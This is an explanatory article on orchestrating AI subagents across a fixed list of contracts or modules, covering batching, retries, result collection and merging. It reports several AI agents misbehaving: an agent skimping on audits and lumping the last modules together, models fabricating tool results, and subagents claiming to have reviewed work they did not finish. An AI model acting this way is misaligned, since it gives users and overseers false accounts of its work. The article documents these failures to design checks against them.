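In Tag1's *How to deal with AI Agents that Phone It In* (2025), Scott Hadfield, an engineer at a web consultancy, describes a loop that went wrong when a model was controlling it. He wanted security audits of 25 modules, which are add-ons for the website software Drupal. One agent, running Claude Sonnet in Claude Code, had to find the modules and start an audit agent on each. The first few audits were solid, but later ones seemed to rely on guesses about what a module did. After 18 modules, the agent announced that it would put the remaining six into a single audit, which turned out poorly. That makes only 24 modules, so the agent may also have lost count, unless another audit was still running.

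Hadfield calls this "planner fatigue". He thinks the agent skimped on the audits because it was also trying to finish the list. He replaced the first agent with a short script that started the audit agent once per module. His account doesn't establish that conflicting goals were the cause, because it covers only one job and the script also separated each audit from the earlier ones.

An orchestrator that writes every assignment itself can also leave out a range. After compaction, for example, its context might record its progress as "about contract 200", and it might resume at 0211. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes ordinary subagents as suited to a few delegated tasks per turn, partly because every result goes into the orchestrator's context window.

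Hadfield still prefers to let a model control the loop for research and other work where the next step depends on what the agents find. With a fixed list, the next step is always the next batch, so a model has little to decide.

### The loop in code

A program-held loop can be very short:

```
ids = read("work_list.csv")
batches = split(ids, size=10)

if sorted(join(batches)) != sorted(ids):
    stop("an identifier is missing or repeated")

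for batch in batches, up to 16 at a time:
    answers = run_subagent(brief, batch)
    save(batch, answers)
```

The check in the middle compares identifiers because a count could still be correct if one contract was assigned twice and another was missed. Rounding is a common cause of missed contracts. If a late addition brings the list to 1,201 contracts, a script that divides by ten and rounds down will create 120 full batches and leave one contract unassigned.

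Overlaps do less harm in a review than gaps. The company pays to have the same contract reviewed twice and may get conflicting answers. Overlaps matter more when agents edit files, because two agents can overwrite each other's changes. OpenAI's *Subagents* therefore advises starting with tasks that mostly involve reading, and Anthropic suggests giving each file in a migration its own isolated copy.

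### Dynamic workflows in Claude Code

Anthropic released dynamic workflows in late May 2026. The model writes the loop, but a program runs it:

1. The user asks for a workflow, and Claude writes a script in the programming language JavaScript.
2. Claude Code shows the planned phases and, in most interactive modes, asks for approval. The user can open the script at this point.
3. A separate program, the runtime, executes the script in the background. The command `agent()` starts one subagent, `pipeline()` runs one for each item on a list, and `parallel()` runs a set of them and waits for all to finish.
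4. The results stay in the script's variables, and only the final answer enters Claude's context.

Anthropic designed workflows to counter the gradual loss of details from the original request, Claude's tendency to favour its own findings when it has to judge them, and "agentic laziness". Separate subagents with narrow goals should reduce all three. Anthropic offers no measurements of this, but the OverclaimBench experiment supports the general idea that subagents improve coverage.

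A workflow can run up to 16 subagents at once by default, or fewer on a computer with few processors, and users can raise the limit to 256. A single run can start at most 1,000 subagents in total, so the company can't give each of its 1,200 contracts a separate one. With 120 batches, it would need only 240 subagents even if a second one checked each batch.

A single `pipeline()` or `parallel()` call accepts at most 4,096 items. The runtime rejects a longer list with an error instead of processing the first 4,096, because Anthropic wanted to avoid silently dropping part of a job.

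The default size guideline could cause more trouble than these limits. Under it, Claude aims for fewer than ten subagents, and nine would have to handle about 133 contracts each. Even with the "large" setting, which is fewer than 50, each subagent would have about 24 contracts. The guideline is only advice, so the company should explicitly ask for batches of ten.

A workflow script can't open files, so it has to get the list another way. Anthropic's sample script has a subagent list the files to audit, which again risks an incomplete list. A saved workflow can instead receive a list as input, but Claude passes it in, so a model may still have to copy 1,200 identifiers. It would be safer to have ordinary code write the identifiers into the saved script, which users can edit. The script can then check that it has 1,200 distinct identifiers before starting any subagents.

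Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* (2026) describes a much larger job. Jarred Sumner used workflows to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Hundreds of agents worked in parallel, with two reviewers for each file. The new version had about 750,000 lines, passed 99.8% of the existing tests, and took eleven days from the first commit to the merge. So the method can handle a long list, but the translation had a large test suite that could expose missing parts, and the contract review has nothing similar.

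### One worker per row in Codex

OpenAI built a stricter version for Codex, a tool called `spawn_agents_on_csv`. OpenAI's *Subagents* labels it experimental. It takes a CSV file, a simple text table, with one row per item:

1. The user or the model supplies the file and one instruction with placeholders, such as "Review {path}". The tool fills in the values from each row.
2. An ID column gives every item a stable identifier.
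3. The tool starts one worker, or subagent, per row. By default, six can be open at once and each has 1,800 seconds, or half an hour.
4. Each worker must report exactly once. An output schema, a description of the required fields, sets the format of the answer.
5. The tool exports a new table with the original rows, the answers, and a status and any error for each row.

A row without an answer stays in the final table, marked with an error. This makes the table easier to check than a list of findings.

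The developers also reduced the model's role while building the tool. According to the code change *Agent jobs (spawn_agents_on_csv) + progress UI* (2026), reviewers objected to complex controls and unpredictable monitoring. The developers removed the separate commands for running, resuming, monitoring and exporting a job. Jobs now start when the model calls the tool and export their results automatically when they succeed.

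If the company used batches of ten, each row would hold ten identifiers. The ID column would identify only the batch, and code would still have to check the ten contracts inside it. With one contract per row, the table would show the status of every contract. By the earlier estimates, this needn't use more input tokens than batching if the workers share cached instructions.

OpenAI's sample prompt has the model create the CSV file. If the model leaves out 36 rows, the tool will process only the other 1,164. The company should export the file from its frozen work list instead.

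A later version of OpenAI's documentation omits the tool, so current versions of Codex may not have it. A developer could build the same design around the loop above.

Other products divide the decisions differently. LOTUS is a software library for processing collections of documents with language models. Its planner chooses how to split the collection unless the user supplies a plan, and the result includes the plan used, according to LOTUS's *Agentic Map-Reduce*. OpenAI's Symphony uses a project board as the work list and assigns an agent to every open task.

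### Reading the script before it runs

A program applies its rules to every item, but when a model writes the program, those rules may be wrong. A script might process only the first 100 contracts as a sensible-looking way to save money, and it would do so on every run. Someone should therefore read it before it starts. These are the main things to look for in a workflow script:

| Line in the script | Effect | Correction |
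|---|---|---|
| `ids.slice(0, 100)` | Processes only the first 100 contracts | Use the whole list |
| `ids.filter(...)` before the work starts | Leaves out contracts that fail some test | Record exclusions on the work list, with approval |
| `agent("List every contract...")` | Has a model draw up the list again | Use the frozen list |
| `results.filter(Boolean)` | Removes empty results, including those of failed subagents | Keep every result next to its identifiers |

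The last line comes from Anthropic's sample script. A failed subagent leaves an empty entry in the results, and the filter deletes it. If one of the 120 batches fails, the script returns 119 results. Later results also shift position, so it is hard to tell which batch is missing unless each result includes its identifiers.

A stopping rule can also be wrong for the job. Anthropic suggests searching for unreliable tests until two rounds in a row find nothing new. That makes sense when the total number is unknown, but a review of a known set of contracts should continue until no batches are left.

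Claude Code doesn't always give the user a chance to read the script first. In auto mode, it asks for approval only the first time a workflow starts, and not at all with the ultracode setting. It never asks in non-interactive runs, so for these the company should use a saved script that someone has already read.

The trial batch that a lawyer reads first has to run as a separate workflow, because users can't give a workflow new instructions partway through.

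### Asking for subagents

A prompt like "review all 1,200 contracts" may not start any subagents on its own. In Claude Code, the user can ask for a workflow or include the keyword `ultracode`. The keyword works only in a prompt that a person types, so it has no effect in a scheduled task. With the ultracode setting on, Claude decides when a task needs a workflow.

Codex on a user's own computer delegates work to subagents when the user asks, or when a project's standing instructions call for it. ChatGPT Work, which runs in OpenAI's hosted environment, also needs an explicit request at most settings, but at the Ultra setting it can delegate without being asked. OpenAI recommends specifying in the request how to divide the work, whether to wait for all the subagents, and what they should return. For a long list, the request should also include the batch size and the name of the file that contains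 the identifiers.

### What to tell each subagent

Each subagent receives a brief, the written instructions for its part of the job. It starts with an empty context, so anything the user told the orchestrator has to be in the brief if the subagent needs it. A vague brief for ten contracts might be:

> Look through the next ten supplier contracts and report any problems with liability for delivery damage.

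The subagent can't know which contracts are "next". "Any problems" also invites it to mention only the contracts that stand out. If it describes three, nobody can tell whether it read the other seven. A precise brief for the same ten contracts would be longer:

> Read these ten contracts in full, including amendments: 0112, 0113, 0388, 0389, 0391, 0402, 0518, 0519, 0745, 1033. Each has a folder named after its identifier. For each contract, find out who pays if a delivery causes damage, including damage caused by late delivery. Answer "supplier", "buyer", "shared", "no such clause" or "depends on another document". A contract is done when you have read every page and copied the exact wording that supports your answer, with its page number. If there is no such clause, leave the quotation and page number empty. If you can't open or read a contract, mark it "failed", give the reason and leave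 the answer empty. If the answer depends on a document you don't have, name that document. Never infer an answer from another contract. Return one record per contract with the fields identifier, status, answer, quotation, page and note. Before you finish, check that you have exactly ten records and that their identifiers match the list.

The brief lists every contract because related contracts share a batch, so the numbers in a batch aren't consecutive. A range such as "0112 to 1033" would include hundreds of contracts that belong to other subagents.

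The last instruction doesn't guarantee that the subagent will read all ten. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, telling models to process every text didn't reliably help. The instruction is mainly useful because a complete answer always has ten records with known identifiers, which code can check.

Both Claude Code and the Codex tool can enforce the format through a schema, but a schema that is too strict can cause answers to be lost. If it requires a quotation for every contract, a subagent that finds no relevant clause has to invent a quotation or return a record that doesn't match the schema. In Claude Code, a subagent's whole output fails if it still doesn't match after five attempts, so one contract without the clause could cause the company to lose the answers for the other nine. The schema should allow an empty quotation when the result is "no such clause", "failed" or "depends on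 another document".

If a program runs the loop, it can use one template for all 120 batches and change only the identifiers, so a lawyer can check the wording once. If a model runs it, the model may phrase each brief differently, and reviewing the briefs requires a record of what it sent. Claude Code's progress view for workflows shows each subagent's full prompt. Briefs in Codex may be harder to review. In June 2026, OpenAI began encrypting messages between agents in one version of its multi-agent system, and the Codex user ignatremizov complained in *Regression* that this had removed the readable record of the subagents' tasks.

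### How long the job takes

The earlier estimate allowed two minutes per contract. Suppose the trial shows that a whole batch of ten takes only six minutes. With B batches, w workers at a time and t minutes per batch, the job takes:

time = (B ÷ w, rounded up) × t

| Workers at once | Rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 12 hours |
| 6 | 20 | 2 hours |
| 16 | 8 | 48 minutes |
| 60 | 2 | 12 minutes |

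The Codex tool defaulted to six workers, and dynamic workflows default to 16. With 16 workers, the last round has only eight batches, so 15 workers would finish just as quickly. Sixty workers would save another 36 minutes but use up the account's allowance faster.

Real batches take different amounts of time. If one batch takes 30 minutes and starts in the last round, the job with 16 workers takes 72 minutes instead of 48. Starting that batch first brings the total back to 48, provided the program gives each worker a new batch as soon as the worker is free. The program can estimate which batches will take longest by adding up the lengths of the contracts in each one.

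## Collecting every subagent's result

With 16 subagents at a time, the review could take under an hour, but the company can use only the answers that come back. Suppose each of the 120 batches returns its answers with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The chance that all 120 do so is 0.98^120, or about 9%. On average, a run loses 2.4 batches, or 24 contracts.

If the harness retries each failed batch once, and the second attempt is as likely to work as the first, a batch is lost only when both attempts fail, which has probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. The chance of a full set then rises to 0.9996^120, or about 95%, and the retries add about 2% more work. But the harness can retry only the failures it detects, and it may miss some lost answers.

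### The way back to the orchestrator

A subagent works in its own context, so the harness has to pass its answer to the orchestrator. Claude Code passes on only the subagent's final message, according to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*. If the orchestrator waits for the subagent, the message arrives as the result of a tool call with the status `completed`. By default, though, subagents run in the background, so the tool call returns immediately with the status `async_launched` and the final message arrives in a later turn.

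An answer can disappear at several points along the way:

| What goes wrong | What the orchestrator may receive |
|---|---|
| The subagent never starts because too many are running | An error |
| It crashes or runs out of time | An error, or nothing |
| A rate limit or server error cuts it off | Part of an answer, or the text of the error |
| Safeguards stop it | A refusal |
| It writes its findings and then a short closing message | Only the closing message |
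| Its report waits in a queue | Nothing until the orchestrator's turn ends |
| The orchestrator finishes first | Nothing |

By default, Claude Code won't start another subagent while 20 are running in a session. It returns an error that includes an instruction not to retry. An orchestrator that tried to start all 120 subagents at once could get about 100 of these errors, and would have to come back to those batches later. Dynamic workflows have their own limits.

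In the code editor Cursor, the main agent sometimes received only a subagent's last few words, something like "full report above", and then ran the subagent again to get the details. Cursor's staff confirmed this in the forum thread *Reports Not Reaching the Main Agent* and advised putting the complete findings in the final message. For the contracts, that means the subagent ends with the ten records and adds nothing after them.

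An orchestrator can also finish too early. OneDev, a software development platform, had a coding agent that could print its success marker and exit while its subagents were still working. The developers added an instruction telling the agent to wait for its subagents. A program that counts the outstanding batches would be more reliable, because it doesn't depend on a model following an instruction.

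The interface can also show the user the wrong status. Cursor's staff reproduced a bug, described in *Subagents false complete*, in which the main chat showed a subagent as completed after the user had only opened it.

### Finished reviews that never arrived

Cursor's built-in subagent Bugbot reviews code changes. In another forum thread, *Subagent (Bugbot) completes but result returns "connection was interrupted"*, a user reported that Bugbot finished reviewing a small change in seconds, but the parent agent received only an error. The complete review, including the final answer, was in a transcript on the user's disk. The error occurred every time, whether or not the parent waited for the result.

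Cursor's staff confirmed that the review had finished and that only the return channel had failed. They said that restarting the review would hit the same fault. Each retry would therefore repeat the same work and lose the result again, even though the answer was already in a file.

Codex had a similar problem in March 2026. *Codex CLI Subagent Gotchas* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises a bug report about a test version in which a subagent finished but the parent received a message about a failed handoff. Vaughan suggests that each subagent write its answer to a file for the parent to read. The file would also survive a crash of the whole session.

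Answers can go missing even when the software works as designed. *Your subagent finished*, a post on the developer blog rulestack, describes two review agents in Claude Code that seemed not to respond. The developers gave up on them, reviewed the work themselves and published it. Both verdicts arrived hours later, when the main agent's long turn ended.

One reviewer had written its verdict as ordinary text instead of sending it to the parent with a messaging tool, so the verdict went only into the reviewer's own transcript. The other had used the tool and received a confirmation, but the harness held the message until the parent's turn ended. Reading the transcripts took five minutes and turned up two findings the developers had missed, including a factual error they had already published.

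They now have every reviewer write its verdict to a file, and they treat messages as optional. They also read a subagent's transcript before declaring it unresponsive. When they need an answer within the current turn, they use an ordinary subagent call that waits for the result.

For the contract review, a program can collect the 120 results without depending on an orchestrator to read its messages, but the program still needs a rule for what counts as an answer.

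### Telling "nothing found" from "no answer"

If the workers in a security scan return only the flaws they find, a worker that crashes and a worker that reads ten clean files both return nothing. In Cognition's method, the reduce stage takes only the batches that produced findings, so another part of the system has to record which of the others finished.

The company's brief avoids this ambiguity by requiring one record for every contract. When a contract has no such clause, the subagent must write "No such clause" with an identifier next to it, so a missing record means that no subagent answered for that contract.

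If a subagent crashes, its ten contracts therefore stay open on the work list.

Older versions of Claude Code blurred the difference in several ways, according to Anthropic:

- Before version 2.1.199, if a usage limit or repeated server error ended a subagent's run, Claude could receive the error text as if it were the subagent's findings.
- Before 2.1.208, a subagent whose list of permitted tools contained only misspelled names started without any tools, and could return an empty result.
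- Before 2.1.211, Claude sometimes reported results for a background subagent that was still working.

Anthropic's release notes also list a fix for subagents that failed silently, without passing on their partial work, when a rate limit or server error cut them off. Current versions return a partial answer with a note that the subagent didn't finish, or report an error if it had written nothing. Since version 2.1.246, Claude Code marks the output as partial if a subagent reaches its limit on turns. A company running an older version should check which of these cases it can recognise.

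A partial answer can still be useful. If a subagent returns seven records before a server error stops it, the code can keep those that pass the evidence check and mark the other contracts as pending. The seventh record needs a close look because the interruption may have cut it short.

Models sometimes mistake partial results for complete ones. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) documents a fault in Claude Code in which compaction summaries recorded partial output from timed-out commands as confirmed results, and later sessions relied on these summaries without checking them. A model may also invent missing results. In *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?*, yurukusa (2026) cites a bug report about invented tool output when part of a parallel batch was cancelled or seemed empty.

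Neither source shows how often this happens. Still, code can check whether a valid record exists for contract 0388, so there is little reason to have a model judge whether the answer arrived.

### One report from every worker

Under the "exactly once" rule in Codex's CSV tool, if a worker exits without reporting a result, Codex treats that as an error and records it in the worker's row.

The time limit covers workers that neither report nor exit. At the default of 1,800 seconds, a batch that normally takes six minutes has five times as long as it needs. A sample configuration in Vaughan's *Codex CLI Multi-Agent Patterns in Production* sets the limit to 300 seconds, which would cut off a typical batch of ten contracts.

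Vaughan also recommends comparing the number of rows in the results with the number in the input. That would catch a truncated table, but not a worker that exited silently, because that worker's row would still be in the results. Counting the rows by status would catch both.

The code should also count only one report per batch, because a worker that seems to have failed may only be slow. If the harness starts a replacement and both workers report, the batch's ten contracts have two sets of answers. The code should label each result with its contract identifiers and attempt number, accept one result and keep the other out of the totals. If the two results differ on who pays for damage, a lawyer should look at that contract.

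OpenAI and Anthropic also offer batch interfaces, which process large sets of model requests at a discount, with a 24-hour limit. They would suit a design that sends each contract's full text in a single call, but they don't run an agent loop. The customer gives every request its own `custom_id`, because the results can come back in a different order.

Anthropic's results file labels each request as succeeded, errored, canceled or expired. OpenAI puts successful responses in an output file and lists requests that ran out of time in a separate error file, with the code `batch_expired`. Someone who opens only OpenAI's output file will find the expired contracts missing, with no explanation.

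### Carrying on with partial results

A harness needs a rule for whether one failed worker stops the whole job. With the 0.98 success rate and no retries, only 9% of runs would finish if the job stopped at the first failure. Carrying on is usually better when the contracts are separate, since a failure in one batch doesn't make the answers in the other 119 wrong.

Conductor's *Massively Parallel Agents* takes this approach. Conductor is software that runs multi-step jobs, and its sample program starts 100 subagents that each write a short profile of one country. Each subagent gets up to three retries. If one still fails, the coordinator writes its report from the results it has, because the setting that stops the job at the first failure is off by default.

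The coordinator's instructions call for a short report grouped by region but don't require a list of missing countries. If three workers failed, a reader might not notice that Mongolia was absent. Conductor does advise developers to decide in advance what a result of 97 out of 100 means for their users. In the contract review, a 3% failure rate would leave 36 contracts without an answer, so the company should accept a partial table only if it identifies those contracts and explains why each has no answer.

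Some workers finish normally without settling the question. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HTN-Orchestrate*, built a research system that records this separately. Each task has a status of pending, running, completed or failed, and a completed task also has an outcome:

- **Resolved** means that evidence supports a complete answer.
- **Exhausted and unresolved** means that the agents have tried the available routes but still lack a decisive fact. The system keeps the partial evidence.

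A separate field gives the reason if the work itself failed. When the whole job runs out of time or other resources, the system reports which requirements remain open instead of treating the end of the run as success.

The system reached 89.73% on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, which was 2.45 points above a rival design using the same model. Deng and colleagues didn't test the outcome field on its own, so the score doesn't show how much it helped. The distinction is still useful because each outcome calls for a different next step:

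| Record for a contract | Type of outcome | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| "No such clause" | Resolved | Include it in the sample that a person rereads |
| "Depends on another document" | Exhausted and unresolved | Find the document and reopen the item |
| "Failed: file won't open" | Failed, with a known cause | Get a readable copy |
| No record | Failed, with an unknown cause | Read the transcript, then retry |

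Recording all four as "no clause found" would make the table look complete, but the company would have no idea which contracts needed attention.

### When a retry fails again

The 95% figure depends on the second attempt being independent of the first. But a 400-page contract may exceed the time limit on every attempt, and a contract for explosives may keep triggering a model's safeguards.

Suppose that 1% of the batches always fail, while the rest have about a 1% chance of failing on each attempt. The first attempt still succeeds about 98% of the time, but one retry now raises the chance of a full set from 9% to only about 30%. Further retries can't raise it above 0.99^120, which is also about 30%. On average, 12 contracts will have no result, however many times the harness retries.

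The MapReduce system at Google faced an older form of this problem. In their 2004 paper, *MapReduce*, Jeffrey Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat explain that certain records could crash a user's program every time, sometimes because of a bug in outside code that the user couldn't fix. Their solution was an optional mode that skipped such records:

1. Before processing a record, the worker noted its sequence number.
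2. If the program crashed, the worker sent that number to the master, the process that assigned the work.
3. Once the master had seen more than one failure on the same record, it had the next attempt skip that record.

Dean and Ghemawat considered dropping the bad item acceptable for some jobs, such as a statistical analysis of a large data set. A contract review can use the same method to find the bad item, but the harness has to keep that contract on the work list, marked as failed.

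MapReduce also counted its inputs and outputs automatically. If a program was supposed to produce one output for every input, the user could check that the two totals matched. The master counted each task only once, so retries didn't inflate the totals. If the company submitted 1,200 contracts and got back 1,190 answers, it would know that ten were missing, but it would need the identifiers to find out which ones.

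The next attempt should depend on why the last one failed. If it hit a temporary rate limit, waiting may be enough. Conductor's sample sets a five-second delay between retries. If the calls fail immediately and the delay stays the same, the first attempt and three retries all fall within about 15 seconds, which is too short for a limit that resets every minute. Because one limit can stop all 16 workers at once, they should also restart at slightly different times. For subscribers, Claude Code now automatically retries temporary rate-limit errors after a delay.

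If a batch repeatedly times out or crashes, the harness can run its ten contracts one at a time, which isolates the bad contract and recovers the other nine. Repeatedly halving the batch would take up to eight calls instead of ten, but those calls would read up to 20 contracts' worth of text instead of ten, because they would reread the good contracts grouped with the bad one. For a batch of ten, running the contracts singly is simpler and cheaper. Any contracts that need a comparison can be compared afterwards.

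Refusals need a different method. When safeguards stop a subagent, Anthropic's Claude Code has, since 6 November 2026, instructed the main agent to retry with a narrower prompt or tell the user, instead of doing the subagent's work itself. If the subagent was reviewing a contract, the narrower prompt might include only the pages on delivery and liability. The record would then have to state that the subagent hadn't read the whole contract. If the retry also fails, a lawyer can read the contract.

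Claude Code can switch a subagent to a fallback model when its usual one is unavailable, and it adds a line to the report when this happens. The company should record the switch with the answer, because its pilot tested only the original model.

When the alternatives run out, the harness should mark the contract as failed and record the attempts. With a note such as "timed out twice in a batch and once alone, 412 pages", the next person knows where to start. If the orchestrator instead writes "unable to process some contracts", it reports the gap but loses that information.

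### Claims that nobody checked

A subagent's answer can be false even if it arrives intact, and an orchestrator may pass it on unchecked, as Anthropic acknowledges of Claude Opus 5. If a subagent reads six contracts but reports that it reviewed all ten, the orchestrator may include all ten in its own total and report that confidently to the user, without having opened any of the files itself.

Claude Code gives the orchestrator each subagent's report under a header that marks it as subagent output, and scans the report for text that imitates commands or system messages. This protects against hidden instructions in the files the subagent read. The scan doesn't check whether the subagent did what it reported, so a false "all ten reviewed" passes through unchanged.

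Idle notices can create the same false impression without any claim from the subagent. In a Claude Code mode described by claudefa.st, the lead agent receives a notice when another agent goes idle. The notice contains no findings, so a lead that mistakes it for a completion report will move on without having seen the work.

The company can check most of this with code instead of another model. The code should ignore the sentence "all ten reviewed" and count the valid records. To confirm that each contract's text reached the subagent, the code can search the subagent's transcript, which Claude Code saves separately and keeps for 30 days by default.

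The orchestrator can use these checked totals in its report to the user. If 1,190 contracts have accepted records, the report should give that number and name the other ten, even if all 120 subagents reported success.

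## Merging results without losing findings

The company wants the 1,190 accepted records turned into a table with the answer for every contract and a two-page memo to its board about the largest risks. Code can build the table by joining the records on their identifiers, without leaving anything out. The memo is a synthesis, a new text that combines many results, and its author has to leave out almost everything.

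If an agent system outputs only a synthesis, readers will never see the findings that the model leaves out, even if a subagent found them and reported them back.

### Joining records with code

The join should start from the work list and look up the record for each identifier:

```
for id in work_list:
    table[id] = records.get(id, "missing")
```

A contract without a record gets a row that reads "missing". If the code went through the records instead, the ten contracts without one wouldn't appear in the table.

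Small mistakes can still lose rows. A spreadsheet program may turn the identifier 0388 into the number 388, which no longer matches the list. A second record with the same identifier can overwrite the first. Some tools for combining tables drop rows without a match in both tables by default. Comparing the identifiers before and after the join catches all of these mistakes except the overwritten record, so the code should also stop if it finds a duplicate identifier.

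### How a synthesis loses findings

A model writing a synthesis may reject a point because it conflicts with something else in its context or memory. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) gives an example from a search system. A subagent correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the orchestrator concluded "Subagent is wrong" because it recalled the year as 2022.

Points that only one worker raised are especially easy to drop, and they can be valuable. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, searched one production program for security flaws with 24 combinations of models and software. Of the confirmed flaws, 14.3% were each found by only one model, so keeping only the flaws that more than one model found would have dropped about one in seven. Kankariya and Arık (2026), in *PoTRE*, had four agents solve the same puzzles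 by different methods. One had a lower average accuracy but solved 14% of the puzzles that all the others missed. In the contract review, only one subagent reads each contract, so no finding has a second worker to support it.

Merging can also drop caveats and numbers while keeping the main point. "The supplier pays up to €50,000, unless the buyer chose the carrier" might become "the supplier generally pays". A reader of the second sentence has no reason to suspect that a limit and an exception are missing.

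Software can't yet detect such omissions reliably from the text alone. In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) changed one fact in the source and measured how much this altered the probability a model assigned to the same summary. A large change would suggest that the summary depended on the fact. They tested the method on 80 pairs of summaries, where one summary in each pair covered a fact and the other omitted it. After they adjusted for harmless rewording, the method scored 0.59 to 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

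Length limits force further cuts. In *Don't Scroll Back* (2026), a prompt for merging summaries requires the model to preserve all factual details and stay within a strict token limit. If the details don't fit, the model can't do both, and the prompt doesn't require it to report what it cut. *A-MapReduce* (2026) caps the number of points in a merged list of the system's own lessons from earlier tasks, where losing one does little harm. The same cap on a list of security flaws could remove a serious one.

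### Planted markers in AgentCollabBench

*AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) measured how well information survives as it passes through a team of agents. Of its 900 tasks, 232 test this, and the rest cover other problems such as the spread of false beliefs. The researchers gave one agent a marker, such as the identifier of a security rule, and checked which later agents repeated it word for word. A score of 100% means the marker reached the final layer of agents.

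The arrangement of the agents made a large difference. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next. In a converging arrangement, several agents send their outputs to one agent that combines them, as in a fan-out with a merge step.

| Model | All arrangements | Chain | Converging | Every agent connected to every other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 mini | 80.3% | 75.9% | 49.4% | 100% |
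| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 84.5% | 83.9% | 64.4% | 100% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 94.0% | 97.4% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 62.6% | 48.3% | 20.7% | 100% |

When one agent's output contained the marker, the next agent in a chain omitted it in 3–40% of cases, depending on the model. In converging arrangements, the omission rate was 16–65%.

Some of these losses happened before or after the merge. The marker was lost in 90 of the 180 converging runs. In 47 of those, the merging agent received it in at least one output but left it out of its own. In 22, it never reached the merging agent, nearly always because the first agent hadn't mentioned it. In the other 21, it survived the merge but a later agent dropped it.

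In one of the 47 cases, two agents reported to a third, which had to write the configuration for deploying a program. One of the two passed on a "Critical Security Constraint" that all software images must come from an approved private registry. The third agent wrote an otherwise complete configuration, with update rules and resource limits, but left out the registry rule, which shows that labelling a finding "critical" is not enough to ensure that the next agent keeps it.

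The test has some weaknesses. All four models are small and no longer current. The scoring also requires an exact identifier, so an agent could lose points by stating the rule without its label. Mazumder and colleagues found no words from the identifier in any of the 47 merged outputs, but some outputs could still have stated the rule in other words. They suggest telling the merging agent to repeat every constraint, but haven't yet tested this.

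They attribute the perfect scores in the last column to direct delivery, not better reasoning. When every agent receives messages directly from every other agent, no agent has to pass the marker on. For a review, this supports letting the model that writes the memo read the original records instead of summaries.

### Newer models

Tests with newer models also show a gap between reading evidence and reporting it, but they don't isolate the merge step. In the OverclaimBench runs that required subagents, Claude Fable 5 and its subagents read 97.6% of the lines, yet the final reports listed only 75.7% of the planted defects. The gap was much smaller for Claude Opus 5, which read 98.9% of the lines.

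A Fable 5 subagent may have missed a defect or seen only half of it. Or it may have reported the defect, and the main agent left it out of the one-page brief. Smyth and colleagues mention failures to retain or combine findings as a possible cause, but don't say how common these failures were. Comparing the subagents' messages with the final brief would help show which of these happened.

*AgentHop* (2026) tested 19 models on questions about scientific papers. Some models found the right papers but had trouble combining them. When a question required two papers instead of one, the rate at which MiniMax-M2.7 turned the evidence it had found into a correct answer fell by 17 percentage points. For Kimi-K2.5 the drop was 11 points. A memo based on 1,200 contracts combines far more sources, so it needs careful checking.

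### Duplicates that aren't duplicates

When several workers describe the same problem, merging their reports saves the reader time. *One note in three* (2026) made several passes over AI-written medical notes to find errors. A model grouped the 618 verified findings into about 265 distinct errors, so without merging, a reader would have seen each error more than twice on average.

The count depends heavily on the method. Software that used only a similarity score counted between 352 and 529 distinct errors, depending on how similar two descriptions had to be to be merged. The model merged more because it recognised rephrasings that the score missed. The researchers checked 24 of its 167 merged groups by hand and found none wrong, though two were borderline. Only 18 of the 24 were chosen at random, so up to about 15% of the remaining groups could still contain a mistake.

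When it is unclear whether two reports describe the same flaw, it is better to leave them separate. A missed merge only makes someone read about the same flaw twice, whereas a wrong merge can lose a flaw entirely. For example, a report of a missing permission check in the refund function can look much like a report of one in the payout function. If the merged entry names only the refund function, a developer will fix only that one.

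*PROBE* (2026), a benchmark for finding bugs, uses code and then a model to identify duplicate reports. The code calculates six measures of similarity for each pair of reports and discards pairs that are clearly unrelated. In a test, this filter kept 472 of 474 true duplicates. The model then compares the remaining pairs one at a time, seeing only the two reports. The filter's two misses would do little harm, because they would only leave duplicates in the list. It would be more dangerous for the model to judge two different bugs to be the same, because merging them could lose a finding.

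*All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025) describes a system that identifies flaws by the file and line where the program crashes. If the locations differ, three models compare the crash reports, and the system treats them as duplicates when at least two models judge them to be the same flaw. This protects against one model's mistake, though several models can make the same mistake.

Comparing pairs can also create groups that nobody has checked. If a model judges A to be the same as B, and B the same as C, software may group all three without comparing A with C. A long chain of such matches can join quite different findings, so large groups are worth checking again.

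The company doesn't need to remove similar answers from the table of contracts, because each contract is a separate item with its own row, even if two have identical liability clauses. Only the memo needs grouping, for example "these 43 contracts use the same clause", followed by their identifiers.

### Merging in a tree

When the reports are too long for a model to merge in one step, the usual solution is to merge them as a tree. The model merges small groups of reports, then merges the results, and continues until one report is left.

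Akay and colleagues designed a merge of this kind for SPD-RAG, their system with one subagent per document:

1. Software measures how similar the subagents' reports are in meaning.
2. It groups the most similar ones into batches of up to 750,000 tokens.
3. A model merges each batch into a single report.
4. If more than one report remains, the process repeats.

At every level, the same prompt tells the model to preserve exact numbers, names, dates and caveats, keep repeated facts only once, and "Discard tangential content." But whether something is tangential can depend on a report in another batch. Suppose contract 0388 makes the supplier pay only if the carrier is insured. Among similar supply contracts, that condition may look like a detail. It becomes important next to contract 0871, which doesn't require the carrier to have insurance. Because the software groups similar reports first,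 the model may discard the condition at an early level, before it sees the two reports together.

In SPD-RAG's tests, all the reports for each question fitted into one batch, so the repeated merging never ran and the scores don't show how well it works. The contract review wouldn't need repeated merging either, since all its answers would fill less than a quarter of one batch.

Smaller groups need more levels. If a model merges 1,200 reports ten at a time, the number falls to 120, then 12, then 2, then 1, which takes four levels. Suppose each level keeps 97% of the findings that reach it:

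0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.885

About 88.5% of the findings reach the final text. With one finding per report, 138 of the 1,200 are lost, even though each level keeps nearly all the findings it receives. Merging eleven reports at a time would need only three levels and keep about 91.3%, provided the larger groups didn't increase the loss at each level.

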